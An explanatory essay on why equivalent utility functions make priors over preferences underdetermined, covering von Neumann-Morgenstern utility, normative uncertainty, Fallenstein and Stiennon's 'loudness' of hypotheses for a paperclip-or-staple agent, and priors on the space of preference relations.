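# Why equivalent utility functions make it hard to set priors over preferences

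## What does a utility function say, and what does it leave open?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of an agent's choices, and the agent ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, because infinitely many utility functions describe the same preferences over risky options equally well, differing in where they place zero and in the size of their unit. An agent that knows its preferences will behave the same way whichever of these functions it uses. If it is unsure what it should want, it may assign a probability to each of several candidate sets of preferences and average over their utility functions, but the result depends on which unit is used for each candidate. A prior over preferences, meaning an initial assignment of such probabilities, therefore does not by itself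 determine what the agent should do.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent might care about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A holiday in Cardiff for certain is a lottery, and so is a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff with a 70 per cent chance of Amsterdam. A preference relation is a ranking of lotteries, with ties allowed. The agent is indifferent between lotteries that tie.

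The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. That ordering doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to find out. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 60 per cent, Bangkok's utility lies six tenths of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

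This presupposes that she evaluates gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on the preference relation itself:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
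- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, their order does not change.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to do so. A well-known defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument, in which an agent with circular preferences pays a little for each of a series of swaps and ends up with what it started with, minus the money. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this, although they would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

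In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the axioms, which violates independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain sum should also prefer the 34 per cent chance of $2,400. However, the problem with equivalent utility functions arises even for preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

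### The theorem

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has two parts. The first concerns existence: a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected value of u is at least as great. That function is a utility function for the preference relation. The second part concerns uniqueness. If u and u′ are both utility functions for the same preference relation, then

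u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero.

Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. Conversely, any positive affine transformation of u represents the same preferences as u.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof that a utility function exists when the number of outcomes is finite, and the construction shows where the freedom in choosing one comes from. If the agent is not indifferent between the best and worst outcomes, then by continuity each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is then the average of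 the p's, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The construction gives 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, but any two numbers would work if the best outcome gets the larger. The p's then determine the numbers for all the other outcomes. The two free choices correspond to b and a in the formula. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) has since formalised both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a computer checks each step. No further theorem could remove the freedom to choose a and b, because a complete record of how an agent ranks every possible lottery contains no information about either.

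The theorem also leaves open what goes on inside the agent. As Hänni points out, the condition is purely behavioural, and an agent can satisfy it without calculating utilities or even having the concept.

### What survives a change of numbers

Suppose the traveller's tipping point is 60 per cent. One utility function for her is u, with the values 1, 0.6 and 0. Multiplying u by 5 and adding 20 gives another.

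| Outcome | u | 5u + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 25 |
| Bangkok | 0.6 | 23 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 20 |

A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 on the first function and 22.5 on the second, which is lower than Bangkok's utility on both. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 70 per cent, the gamble's expected utility becomes 0.7 on the first and 23.5 on the second, which is higher than Bangkok's on both. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, the expected utility of any lottery over the three cities on the second function is five times its expected utility on the first, plus 20. Multiplying by five and adding 20 preserves order, so the two functions rank all these lotteries the same way.

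The change does not alter ratios of differences, because subtracting one utility from another cancels b and dividing the differences cancels a. The step from Bangkok up to Cardiff, divided by the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok, is 0.4/0.6 in the first column, which equals the 2/3 in the second. The ratio also describes the traveller's behaviour, since it gives the odds of Amsterdam against Cardiff (40 to 60) at which the traveller is indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok.

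The traveller's preferences do not determine the level of utility. Amsterdam is worth 0 on one function and 20 on the other, so the 0 does not mean it is worthless. We also can't say that Bangkok is 60 per cent as good as Cardiff, because the second function makes it 92 per cent. The preferences don't determine the sizes of differences either, since the gap between Cardiff and Bangkok is 0.4 on the first function and 2 on the second.

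The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But if the temperature rises twice as much before noon as after it, it does so on both scales.

Squaring u, however, changes the preferences it represents. The values become 1, 0.36 and 0, so the three cities keep their order, but the coin toss, still at 0.5, now beats Bangkok. Lotteries matter so much to the theory because ranking them, rather than only outcomes that are certain, narrows the allowed transformations from all those that keep the order to just the positive affine ones.

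### Why one agent need not care

For a single agent with known preferences, the values of a and b don't affect which option it should choose, because the option with the highest expected utility under u also has the highest under au + b.

Uncertainty about facts does not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor named Jill must treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a full cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other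 drugs would do better. If every utility is multiplied by ten and increased by seven, A has an expected utility of 907 and the others have 7, so she should still prescribe A.

The mountaineer must guess at the weather without official probabilities, but a similar result applies to her. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function for its beliefs and a utility function that is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. In both Savage's theory and Jill's case, the same utility function values outcomes in every possible state of the world. One of Savage's axioms comes close to requiring this, since it requires that learning which state is actual not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Rescaling the utility function multiplies every outcome's utility by the same a and adds the same b, so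 the ranking of acts does not change.

### Uncertainty about what to want

That requirement fails for an agent that is unsure of its own preferences. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) gives the example of an artificial agent that does not know whether to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe or the number of staples. An outcome is a pair of numbers, one for each kind of object. The agent might know exactly how many paperclips and staples each action would produce and still not know what to do.

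Each candidate for the preferences that the agent should act on is a hypothesis. Here there are two, one that ranks lotteries by the expected number of paperclips and one that ranks them by the expected number of staples. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is its probability that the hypothesis is true. (Some philosophers would rather speak of the probability that the agent's evidence supports, which can differ from what the agent happens to believe.)

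In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) distinguishes empirical from normative uncertainty about what one ought to do. Someone could be sure how badly climate change will harm future generations, which is an empirical question, and still have no idea how much the interests of future people matter compared with those of people alive now, which is a normative question.

The agent that Fallenstein and Stiennon have in mind is supposed to follow the preferences that people would have if they were wiser and had thought for longer. What those preferences are may well be a matter of fact, and the agent could gather evidence about it, for instance by questioning a human. Mathematically, though, this uncertainty differs from Jill's uncertainty about the drugs because resolving it changes how the agent ranks outcomes. When Jill learns that drug B is the lethal one, she changes her mind about what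 will happen if she prescribes it, but she still ranks cure, relief and death the same way. The other agent changes its ranking of the outcomes themselves when it learns that staples are what matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as unclear how to extend expected utility from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about preferences, or whether this is possible at all. The natural approach is to handle both in the same way. The agent multiplies the value each hypothesis gives an option by their credence in that hypothesis, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choice-worthiness, and Ted Lockhart, MacAskill and others have defended versions of it. But the sum now contains several utility functions, each with its own a and b. By the theorem, doubling the paperclip function leaves the preferences it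 describes unchanged, but doing so without also doubling the staple function can change which option has the highest total.

Economists face a similar difficulty when they try to add up the welfare of different people. Two travellers may rank every lottery over the three cities identically, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Their preferences don't determine which of them gains more from going there, so anyone who wants to send the traveller with more to gain needs a further assumption to compare the two. Hänni lists both a country deciding for its citizens and a person weighing several moral theories as possible applications of a single theorem on group decisions by the economist John Harsanyi. But Fallenstein and Stiennon stress that an agent unsure of its preferences can look for evidence about which hypothesis is right, whereas citizens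 with conflicting interests are not rival hypotheses that evidence could decide between.

### Where the problem comes from

Philosophers reached the issue first, through ethics. In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians argued about how to act when unsure whether an action is a sin. The Jansenists held that one must avoid anything with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers began to return to the question in the late twentieth century, in work such as James Hudson's 1989 article "Subjectivization in Ethics". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has received sustained attention only since Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). MacAskill still called it comparatively neglected in his 2014 Oxford thesis, much of which went into *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord.

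Three months after the thesis, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI safety, held a workshop where participants ran into the same problem in formal decision theory. Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon wrote up the discussion in a technical note, which MIRI released on 30 May as the workshop's first report (*New report*, 2014). They considered a machine smarter than humans that could pursue any formally specified goal. They argued that even with a perfect specification of what humanity would want on reflection, the machine would be uncertain what that specification implied and would need some way to act in the meantime.

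The philosophers had mainly asked whether one moral theory's values can be compared with another's. Fallenstein and Stiennon cite MacAskill's argument that intuition often gives grounds for such comparisons, but doubt that it always does. They assume that every hypothesis satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and show that when an agent averages over its hypotheses, each hypothesis's credence and unit combine into one number, which they call its "loudness".

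## Why are credences alone not enough to average over hypotheses?

Suppose the agent that is unsure about paperclips and staples has a machine it can run only once. The machine can make ten paperclips (option A), ten staples (option B) or six of each (option M), and the agent knows what each option will produce. The agent has credence 0.5 that only the number of paperclips matters and credence 0.5 that only the number of staples does.

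To average over the hypotheses, the agent must pick one utility function for each, from the many that describe the same preferences. Suppose it picks the functions that give 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, so that each item of the right kind adds 0.1.

| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility | Average | Average with staple utility doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
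| B: 10 staples | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| M: 6 of each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

M has the highest average, so the agent makes six paperclips and six staples. Doubling the staple function gives another correct description of the staple hypothesis. But with the doubled function, B averages 1 and M averages 0.9, so the agent makes ten staples instead. The agent has learned nothing new, and its credences are still 0.5 each. Both hypotheses also still rank every lottery over paperclips and staples the same way.

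The scale of the staple function, its best value minus its worst, has changed from 1 to 2. Loudness is credence times scale, divided by the total so that the loudnesses sum to one. Credence times scale is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the staple hypothesis and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the paperclip hypothesis, so their loudnesses are 2/3 and 1/3. When both scales were 1, each hypothesis had a loudness of 1/2.

Let L be the loudness of the staple hypothesis. If the agent weights the two 0-to-1 functions by loudness, A scores 1 − L and B scores L, while the compromise M scores 0.6 for every L because both functions value it at 0.6. M is therefore best only when L is between 0.4 and 0.6. At equal credences, this means the staple function's scale must be between two thirds and one and a half times the paperclip function's.

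The two preference relations don't determine whether the scales meet that condition. On the paperclip hypothesis a staple is worth nothing, and on the staple hypothesis a paperclip is worth nothing, so neither hypothesis gives an exchange rate between paperclips and staples. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a philosophy paper on moral uncertainty, describes the same gap between a theory on which only happiness has value and one on which only virtue does. If their values are not comparable, averaging them makes no more sense than averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The paper calls this the "easy problem" because there are several promising answers, and reserves "hard problem" for theories that only rank options.

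In a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *an attempt at preference uncertainty using vnm*, someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong must choose between a hamburger and a vegetarian salad, and the choice again depends on one free number. A reader of the post suggested that the missing information is how bad it is to do the wrong thing if one theory is true, compared with doing the wrong thing if the other is. For our agent, the question is whether making ten staples when only paperclips matter is worse than making ten paperclips when only staples matter. The 0-to-1 functions make these mistakes equally bad, but doubling the staple function makes the second mistake twice as bad.

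Some decisions are far less sensitive to how the hypotheses' values are scaled against each other. MacAskill describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: a man, Greg, and two chimpanzees. She can cure Greg, cure both chimpanzees, or split the drug, which brings Greg to 99 per cent of full health and each chimpanzee to 50 per cent. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it has as much as a human's. If a full cure is worth 100, giving Greg the whole vial is worth 100 on both hypotheses. (MacAskill's table has 0 in one column, which looks like a slip, since Greg recovers either way.) Splitting the drug is worth 99 if chimpanzees don't count and 199 if they do, and giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 or 200. Splitting therefore averages 149, and each alternative averages 100. Splitting would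 still be best if we multiplied all the values on the hypothesis that chimpanzees count by any factor between 1/99 and 99. Susan also has a reason to leave the values as they are, because Greg's recovery has value on both hypotheses and so gives them a common unit, which the paperclip and staple hypotheses lack.

### The formal model

Fallenstein and Stiennon set out the problem in a small formal model with the following parts.

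- Outcomes: in the example, an outcome q is a pair of numbers, such as (6, 6) for six of each.
- Hypotheses: each hypothesis m, which they call a "morality", has a representative that gives outcome q the utility u(m, q).
- Possible worlds: a world ω settles every fact the agent is unsure about, including which hypothesis is true. Write m(ω) for the hypothesis that is true in ω.
- Strategies: a strategy s lays down what the agent will do in every situation it might meet. It can include asking a human a question and acting on the answer.
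- Results: q(ω, s) is the outcome if the agent follows strategy s in world ω.
- Prior: P(ω) is the agent's initial probability for world ω.

The agent's credence in a hypothesis, P(m), is the total probability of the worlds in which m is true. Suppose the agent can ask its owner which object matters before it runs the machine, and expects the owner to name the right one 80 per cent of the time, whichever it is. There are then four worlds. The owner answers correctly in two of them, which have a probability of 0.4 each, and wrongly in the other two, which have a probability of 0.1 each. Paperclips matter in one world of each pair, so the agent's credence in the paperclip hypothesis is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

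The outcome depends on both the world and the agent's strategy, but which hypothesis is true depends only on the world. In this model, the agent can therefore learn what it ought to want but cannot change it.

The obvious plan is to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is

Σ P(ω) · u(m(ω), q(ω, s)),

where the sum runs over all worlds. The formula in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* is nearly the same, except that its probabilities may depend on what the agent does.

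### From expected utility to loudness

The derivation splits each utility function into a part that describes preferences and two parts that are matters of convention. Let floor(m) be the lowest utility that the representative of m gives to any outcome, and let scale(m) be the highest minus the lowest. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the scale gives a normalised function that runs from 0 to 1:

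n(m, q) = (u(m, q) − floor(m)) / scale(m).

A hypothesis that is indifferent between all outcomes has a scale of 0, and we can't divide by that. For such a hypothesis, Fallenstein and Stiennon set n(m, q) to 0. In every case, then,

u(m, q) = scale(m) · n(m, q) + floor(m).

Putting this into the expected utility of a strategy gives

Σ P(ω) · [scale(m(ω)) · n(m(ω), q(ω, s)) + floor(m(ω))],

which we can separate into two sums:

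Σ P(ω) · scale(m(ω)) · n(m(ω), q(ω, s)) + Σ P(ω) · floor(m(ω)).

The sum of the floors does not depend on the strategy s, so it adds the same amount to every strategy's total. The agent can drop it without changing how the strategies rank.

What remains is a weighted sum of normalised utilities, but the weights P(ω) · scale(m(ω)) need not add up to one. Call their total T. It is positive as long as the agent gives some credence to at least one hypothesis that is not indifferent between everything. Dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the strategies either, so we can define a rescaled probability for each world,

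R(ω) = P(ω) · scale(m(ω)) / T,

and the agent will choose the strategy that maximises

Σ R(ω) · n(m(ω), q(ω, s)).

This has the form of an ordinary expected utility, with R in place of P and a 0-to-1 function for every hypothesis. The loudness of a hypothesis is the total of R over the worlds in which it is true. The same scale multiplies the probability of each of those worlds, so

L(m) = P(m) · scale(m) / Σ P(m′) · scale(m′),

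where the sum runs over all the hypotheses m′.

With the staple function doubled, the four worlds of the example look like this:

| What matters | Owner's answer | P | Scale | P × scale | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 4/15 |
| Paperclips | Staples | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/15 |
| Staples | Paperclips | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/15 |
| Staples | Staples | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 8/15 |

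Asking the owner and then making ten of whatever the owner names has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 in the original units, because this strategy achieves the best outcome when the owner is right and the worst when the owner is wrong. Using R and the normalised functions, it scores 4/15 + 8/15 = 0.8, which is 1.2 divided by T (1.5 here). Every other strategy's score is also divided by T, so making ten staples without asking goes from 1 to 2/3.

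The floors drop out only because the agent can't change which hypothesis is true, which *an attempt at preference uncertainty using vnm* also has to assume at this step. An agent that could persuade its owner to care only about staples, and so make the staple hypothesis true, would be affected by the floors. If the staple representative ran from 100 to 101, raising that hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 1 would add 50 to the agent's expected utility even if it made no staples. With a representative running from 0 to 1, which describes the same preferences, the change would add nothing. The model rules out such influence, so only the scales matter within it.

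### What credences do and do not settle

Credence and scale affect the agent's choices only through their product. For example, suppose three agents each have a paperclip function with a scale of 1. The first has a credence of 0.5 in the staple hypothesis and a staple function with a scale of 2, the second has a credence of 2/3 and a scale of 1, and the third has a credence of 0.8 and a scale of 0.5. For all three, the staple hypothesis has a loudness of 2/3. If they also agree on how probable each world is given each hypothesis, they will rank the strategies identically in every decision problem of this kind.

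Specifying both a prior and a set of representatives is partly redundant. With n hypotheses, there are n − 1 credences to choose, since they must sum to one, and n − 1 scales, since multiplying all the functions by the same number has no effect. But the agent's choices depend only on the loudnesses, which also sum to one and so contain only n − 1 free numbers, or one in the two-hypothesis example.

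The redundancy also means that an agent can reach any set of positive loudnesses from any set of positive credences, given the right choice of equivalent utility functions. Fallenstein and Stiennon do this by multiplying each hypothesis's 0-to-1 function by L(m)/P(m), its loudness divided by its credence. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that only paperclips matter and gives the staple hypothesis the other 1 per cent. For the staple hypothesis to have a loudness of 0.7, the paperclip function needs a scale of 0.3/0.99, or about 0.3, and the staple function a scale of 0.7/0.01, or 70. The agent then makes ten staples, although each function still represents its hypothesis's preferences exactly.

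A credence of 0 or 1 is enough to determine the loudness of any hypothesis that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If the credence is 0, the loudness is 0, and if the credence is 1, the loudness is 1, whatever the scale. A hypothesis that is indifferent between all outcomes has a loudness of 0 at any credence.

Between the extremes, positive credences alone rule out very little. With finitely many options, they exclude an option only if some other option, or a lottery over the others, does at least as well on every hypothesis and better on at least one. If the machine could also make four paperclips and four staples, the agent would never choose that, because six of each is better on both hypotheses. In MacAskill's example, a diner named Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She is fairly sure that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case neither dish is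 the better choice, but she gives some credence to the view that it does, on which the risotto is better. She should order the risotto however the two views are scaled against each other. But when hypotheses conflict, as A and B do, the decision can go either way depending on the choice of representatives.

### Why loudness is not a degree of belief

Loudnesses are non-negative and sum to one, so mathematically they form a probability distribution over hypotheses. But Fallenstein and Stiennon deny that we can infer anything from the loudnesses alone about how confident the agent is or should be, because they depend on how we normalise the utility functions. The derivation would work just as well if we picked the standard function for each hypothesis in some other way, but the loudnesses would be different.

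Suppose the model also includes outcomes with up to forty staples, while ten remains the maximum for paperclips. The agent still has equal credences, and its representatives still add 0.1 for each item of the right kind. The staple function now runs from 0 to 4, so the staple hypothesis has a loudness of 0.8. If the machine offers the same three options as before, the agent still makes six of each, because the options still average 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 no longer applies, because ten staples are now worth only 0.25 on the normalised staple function. Suppose we instead normalise by giving a value of 1 to ten items of the right kind, rather than to the best outcome. Both hypotheses then have a loudness of 0.5. The agent is the same under both normalisations, so neither 0.8 nor 0.5 can be its confidence that staples matter.

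The rescaled probabilities of worlds are not beliefs either. In the table of four worlds, the agent's actual probability that the owner will answer "staples" is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, but the corresponding values of R sum to 9/15, or 0.6. This increase comes from doubling the staple function, not from any evidence about the answer. The doubling gives more weight to the worlds in which staples matter, and in those worlds the owner usually says "staples". An agent that treated R as its beliefs would accept unfavourable bets on what its owner would say.

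However, the rescaling doesn't change the probabilities within each hypothesis. If staples are what matters, P gives a probability of 0.8 that the owner says "staples", and R gives 8/15 divided by 10/15, which is also 0.8. This holds in general because the rescaling multiplies the probability of every world in which m is true by the same number, scale(m)/T, which cancels when we divide. (Hypotheses with a scale of 0 are an exception, since R gives all their worlds probability 0 and the conditional probabilities are undefined, but these hypotheses don't influence decisions.) The agent therefore keeps its ordinary beliefs about what the world is like if a given hypothesis is true. So Fallenstein and Stiennon describe a decision problem with these conditional probabilities and a "loudness prior", and leave out the credences in the hypotheses.

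### Should we choose credences at all?

Fallenstein and Stiennon object to describing the problem this way. A credence has an intuitive meaning, and multiplying it by a scale destroys that meaning. Even if only the product affects decisions, we may have separate intuitions about how probable each hypothesis is and which utility function should represent it. It would then be sensible to think about the two separately to arrive at the product.

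They reply that we clearly have intuitions about probabilities, but it is much less clear that we have any about representatives. Those would be judgements of how strong the preferences under one hypothesis are compared with those under another. Such judgements sometimes seem easy to make. In one of MacAskill's examples, James thinks eating meat is somewhat wrong while Jane thinks it is really wrong. Most people would easily understand this comparison between two moral views.

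Fallenstein and Stiennon's reply is stronger in a variant of the problem where the agent is trying to learn the preferences of another agent that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. We use utility functions here only because they describe the other agent's behaviour. Suppose the other agent makes either paperclips or staples, and ours does not yet know which. Nothing about how a paperclip maximiser or a staple maximiser would behave makes one's preferences twice as strong as the other's. With no grounds for choosing the representatives, the loudnesses are somewhat arbitrary too, however carefully the agent has arrived at its credences. Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that we might as well treat the task as choosing a good loudness prior rather than good representatives.

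This identifies what has to be chosen but not how to choose it. Someone who doesn't know whether the staple function should have a scale of 1 or 2 also won't know whether the staple hypothesis should have a loudness of 1/2 or 2/3. She might look at the consequences instead. If making six of each seems clearly right to her, she can infer that the loudness is between 0.4 and 0.6. The LessWrong post *an attempt at preference uncertainty using vnm* recommends this approach. It argues that how probable it must be that meat is acceptable before someone eats it is itself a preference, and that the mathematics should allow any answer. One reader called this a cop-out because it doesn't help people who have some idea how likely each moral theory is but no idea of the theories' relative scale.

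The post also suggests that an agent unsure of the scales could assign probabilities to them and take an average. Another reader showed that this fails because the result depends on which function's scale the agent fixes. Suppose an agent thinks the staple function is equally likely to deserve twice or half the scale of the paperclip function, so its beliefs favour neither object. If it fixes the paperclip function's scale at 1, the average scale for staples is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and staples get more weight. If it fixes the staple function's scale at 1 instead, the average scale for paperclips is 1.25, and paperclips get more weight. The post's author admitted that the difficulty was "pretty serious".

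It can also change what our agent does. If the factor is four instead of two, fixing the paperclip scale at 1 gives staples an average scale of (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. At equal credences, the staple hypothesis then has a loudness of 2.125/3.125, or 0.68, and the agent makes ten staples. Fixing the staple scale at 1 leads it to make ten paperclips instead. The reader who raised the problem added that if we introduced more parameters to correct the average, the agent would be uncertain about those too, and so on without end. Someone else suggested a geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. This gives a ratio of 1 whichever function the agent starts from, but they offered no argument for it and soon agreed that it probably wasn't a good solution overall.

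### How general the result is

Fallenstein and Stiennon describe their formalism as a toy model and do not propose building an AI system with it. They checked their claims only for finite sets of outcomes. They hope the results have counterparts in the infinite case, but set aside the technical questions of which sets of outcomes or worlds can have a probability.

Fallenstein and Stiennon's own example goes beyond what they checked, since they allow any whole number of paperclips and of staples. If there is no upper limit on paperclips and each one adds the same amount of utility, the paperclip function has no highest value. Its scale is infinite, so we can't divide by it to get a function that runs from 0 to 1. The agent would need a limit on the number of paperclips, a utility function that levels off, or some other way to normalise. Capping both objects at ten avoids the problem in the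 example above. Fallenstein and Stiennon also mention, but set aside, the possibility that an agent might be so unsure about what matters that an outcome would have to include every fact about the world.

The derivation assumes that the agent averages over its hypotheses, and Fallenstein and Stiennon leave open whether it should use some other rule. The derivation is also simplest when there are only a few hypotheses, each with a positive credence. An agent might instead consider every possible rate of exchange between paperclips and staples. If it spreads its credence smoothly over these rates, each hypothesis has a credence of zero, and computing L(m)/P(m) would require dividing by zero.

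## What is a prior over preference relations a prior over?

An agent that spreads its credence over every possible preference relation needs a way to describe them all. With n outcomes, a utility function is a list of n numbers, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. For the traveller's three cities, the list (1, 0.6, 0) gives the utilities of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, work out what this space looks like if we treat all lists that describe the same preferences as a single point.

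Subtracting each list's mean removes the freedom to add a constant, and turns (1, 0.6, 0) into roughly (0.47, 0.07, −0.53). The lists that sum to zero form a flat space with one dimension fewer than the number of outcomes, so three outcomes give a plane. Multiplying a list by a positive number moves its point directly towards or away from the origin. A preference relation is therefore a direction from the origin, and the distance from the origin has no effect on preferences.

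Two outcomes allow two directions, one for each strict preference. With three outcomes the directions form a circle, with four they form the surface of a ball, and with n they form an (n − 2)-dimensional sphere. The lists that give every outcome the same utility all map to the origin. The origin has no direction, so it is an extra point, representing total indifference. A prior over preference relations is a probability distribution over the sphere and this extra point.

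### Total indifference

Suppose we halve the list (1, 0.6, 0) again and again. Every list still describes the traveller's preferences exactly, but the lists approach (0, 0, 0), which describes someone who doesn't care where she goes. *Final topology for preference spaces* (Schenone, 2020) uses this flattening to show that total indifference lies next to every other preference. The paper studies rankings of options rather than of lotteries, but the step works for both.

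Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defines a topology on the space of preference relations in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a forum post that came out of joint work with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill. A topology specifies which subsets of a space are open, and so which points count as close to which. In Armstrong's topology, the only open set that contains total indifference is the whole space. No measure of distance can produce a topology with this property, so Durand and colleagues exclude total indifference before they define a distance.

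The economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1983) made the opposite choice in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*. She rescaled every list that isn't constant to run from 0 to 1, then measured ordinary distances between lists. Total indifference is still (0, 0, 0), but every other list now contains a 1, so none can come close to it.

The choice affects whether a rule can combine preferences continuously, so that small changes in the preferences produce only small changes in the result. Chichilnisky proves that, with a finite number of outcomes (at least three), no continuous rule for combining several people's preferences both treats the people alike and returns their shared preference when they all agree. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, illustrates the difficulty with a rule that averages angles on a circle. Two preferences at 1 degree average to 1 degree,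 but if one moves to 359 degrees, only 2 degrees away, the average becomes 180 degrees.

Averaging utility functions of equal length avoids that jump but has another. Suppose one preference stays at 0 degrees while the other moves round the circle. As the second approaches 180 degrees, the average approaches 90. At 180 the two functions cancel, leaving total indifference, and just past 180 the average is close to 270. The average is discontinuous at 180 in Chichilnisky's topology but continuous in Armstrong's, because there every preference is close to total indifference. The agent's behaviour changes just as abruptly under either topology. Lauwers reports that both the demand for continuity and the choice of topology are controversial.

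The extra point, total indifference, does little harm to the prior itself. Its loudness is zero at any credence, so an agent can ignore it when averaging. But the agent can't always rule it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and points out that every possible behaviour is optimal for an agent whose reward is constant. No set of observations can exclude a constant reward, so the paper only requires an algorithm to find the right answer when the true reward isn't constant.

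### Two uniform priors over three cities

With three cities, each of the six strict rankings fills a 60-degree arc of the circle. Where two arcs meet, two of the cities tie. Within the arc that ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, the traveller's tipping point t determines the preference relation, where t is Bangkok's utility when Cardiff's is 1 and Amsterdam's is 0.

Someone with no idea what the traveller wants might choose a uniform prior, meaning one that spreads probability evenly. One candidate is uniform in angle. Another gives each ranking a probability of 1/6 and makes t uniform between 0 and 1. To compare them, let φ be the angle from the middle of the arc, where t = 1/2. Subtracting the mean from (1, t, 0) and applying some trigonometry gives

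tan φ = (2t − 1)/√3,

so φ runs from −30 degrees at t = 0 to 30 degrees at t = 1. If φ is uniform over the arc, its density is 3/π per radian. Multiplying by the rate at which φ changes with t gives the density of t:

(2√3/π) / (1 + (2t − 1)²/3).

Given this ranking, the density of t under the first prior is about 1.10 at t = 1/2 and 0.83 at either end, whereas under the second prior it is 1 throughout. The probability that t lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore 22 per cent under the first prior and 20 per cent under the second. The gap is small, but the preferences don't determine which of the two priors is uniform.

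Both priors also arise from natural ways of drawing utility functions at random. If we draw each city's utility independently from a normal distribution, every angle is equally likely. If we instead draw the utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the middle utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so t is uniform.

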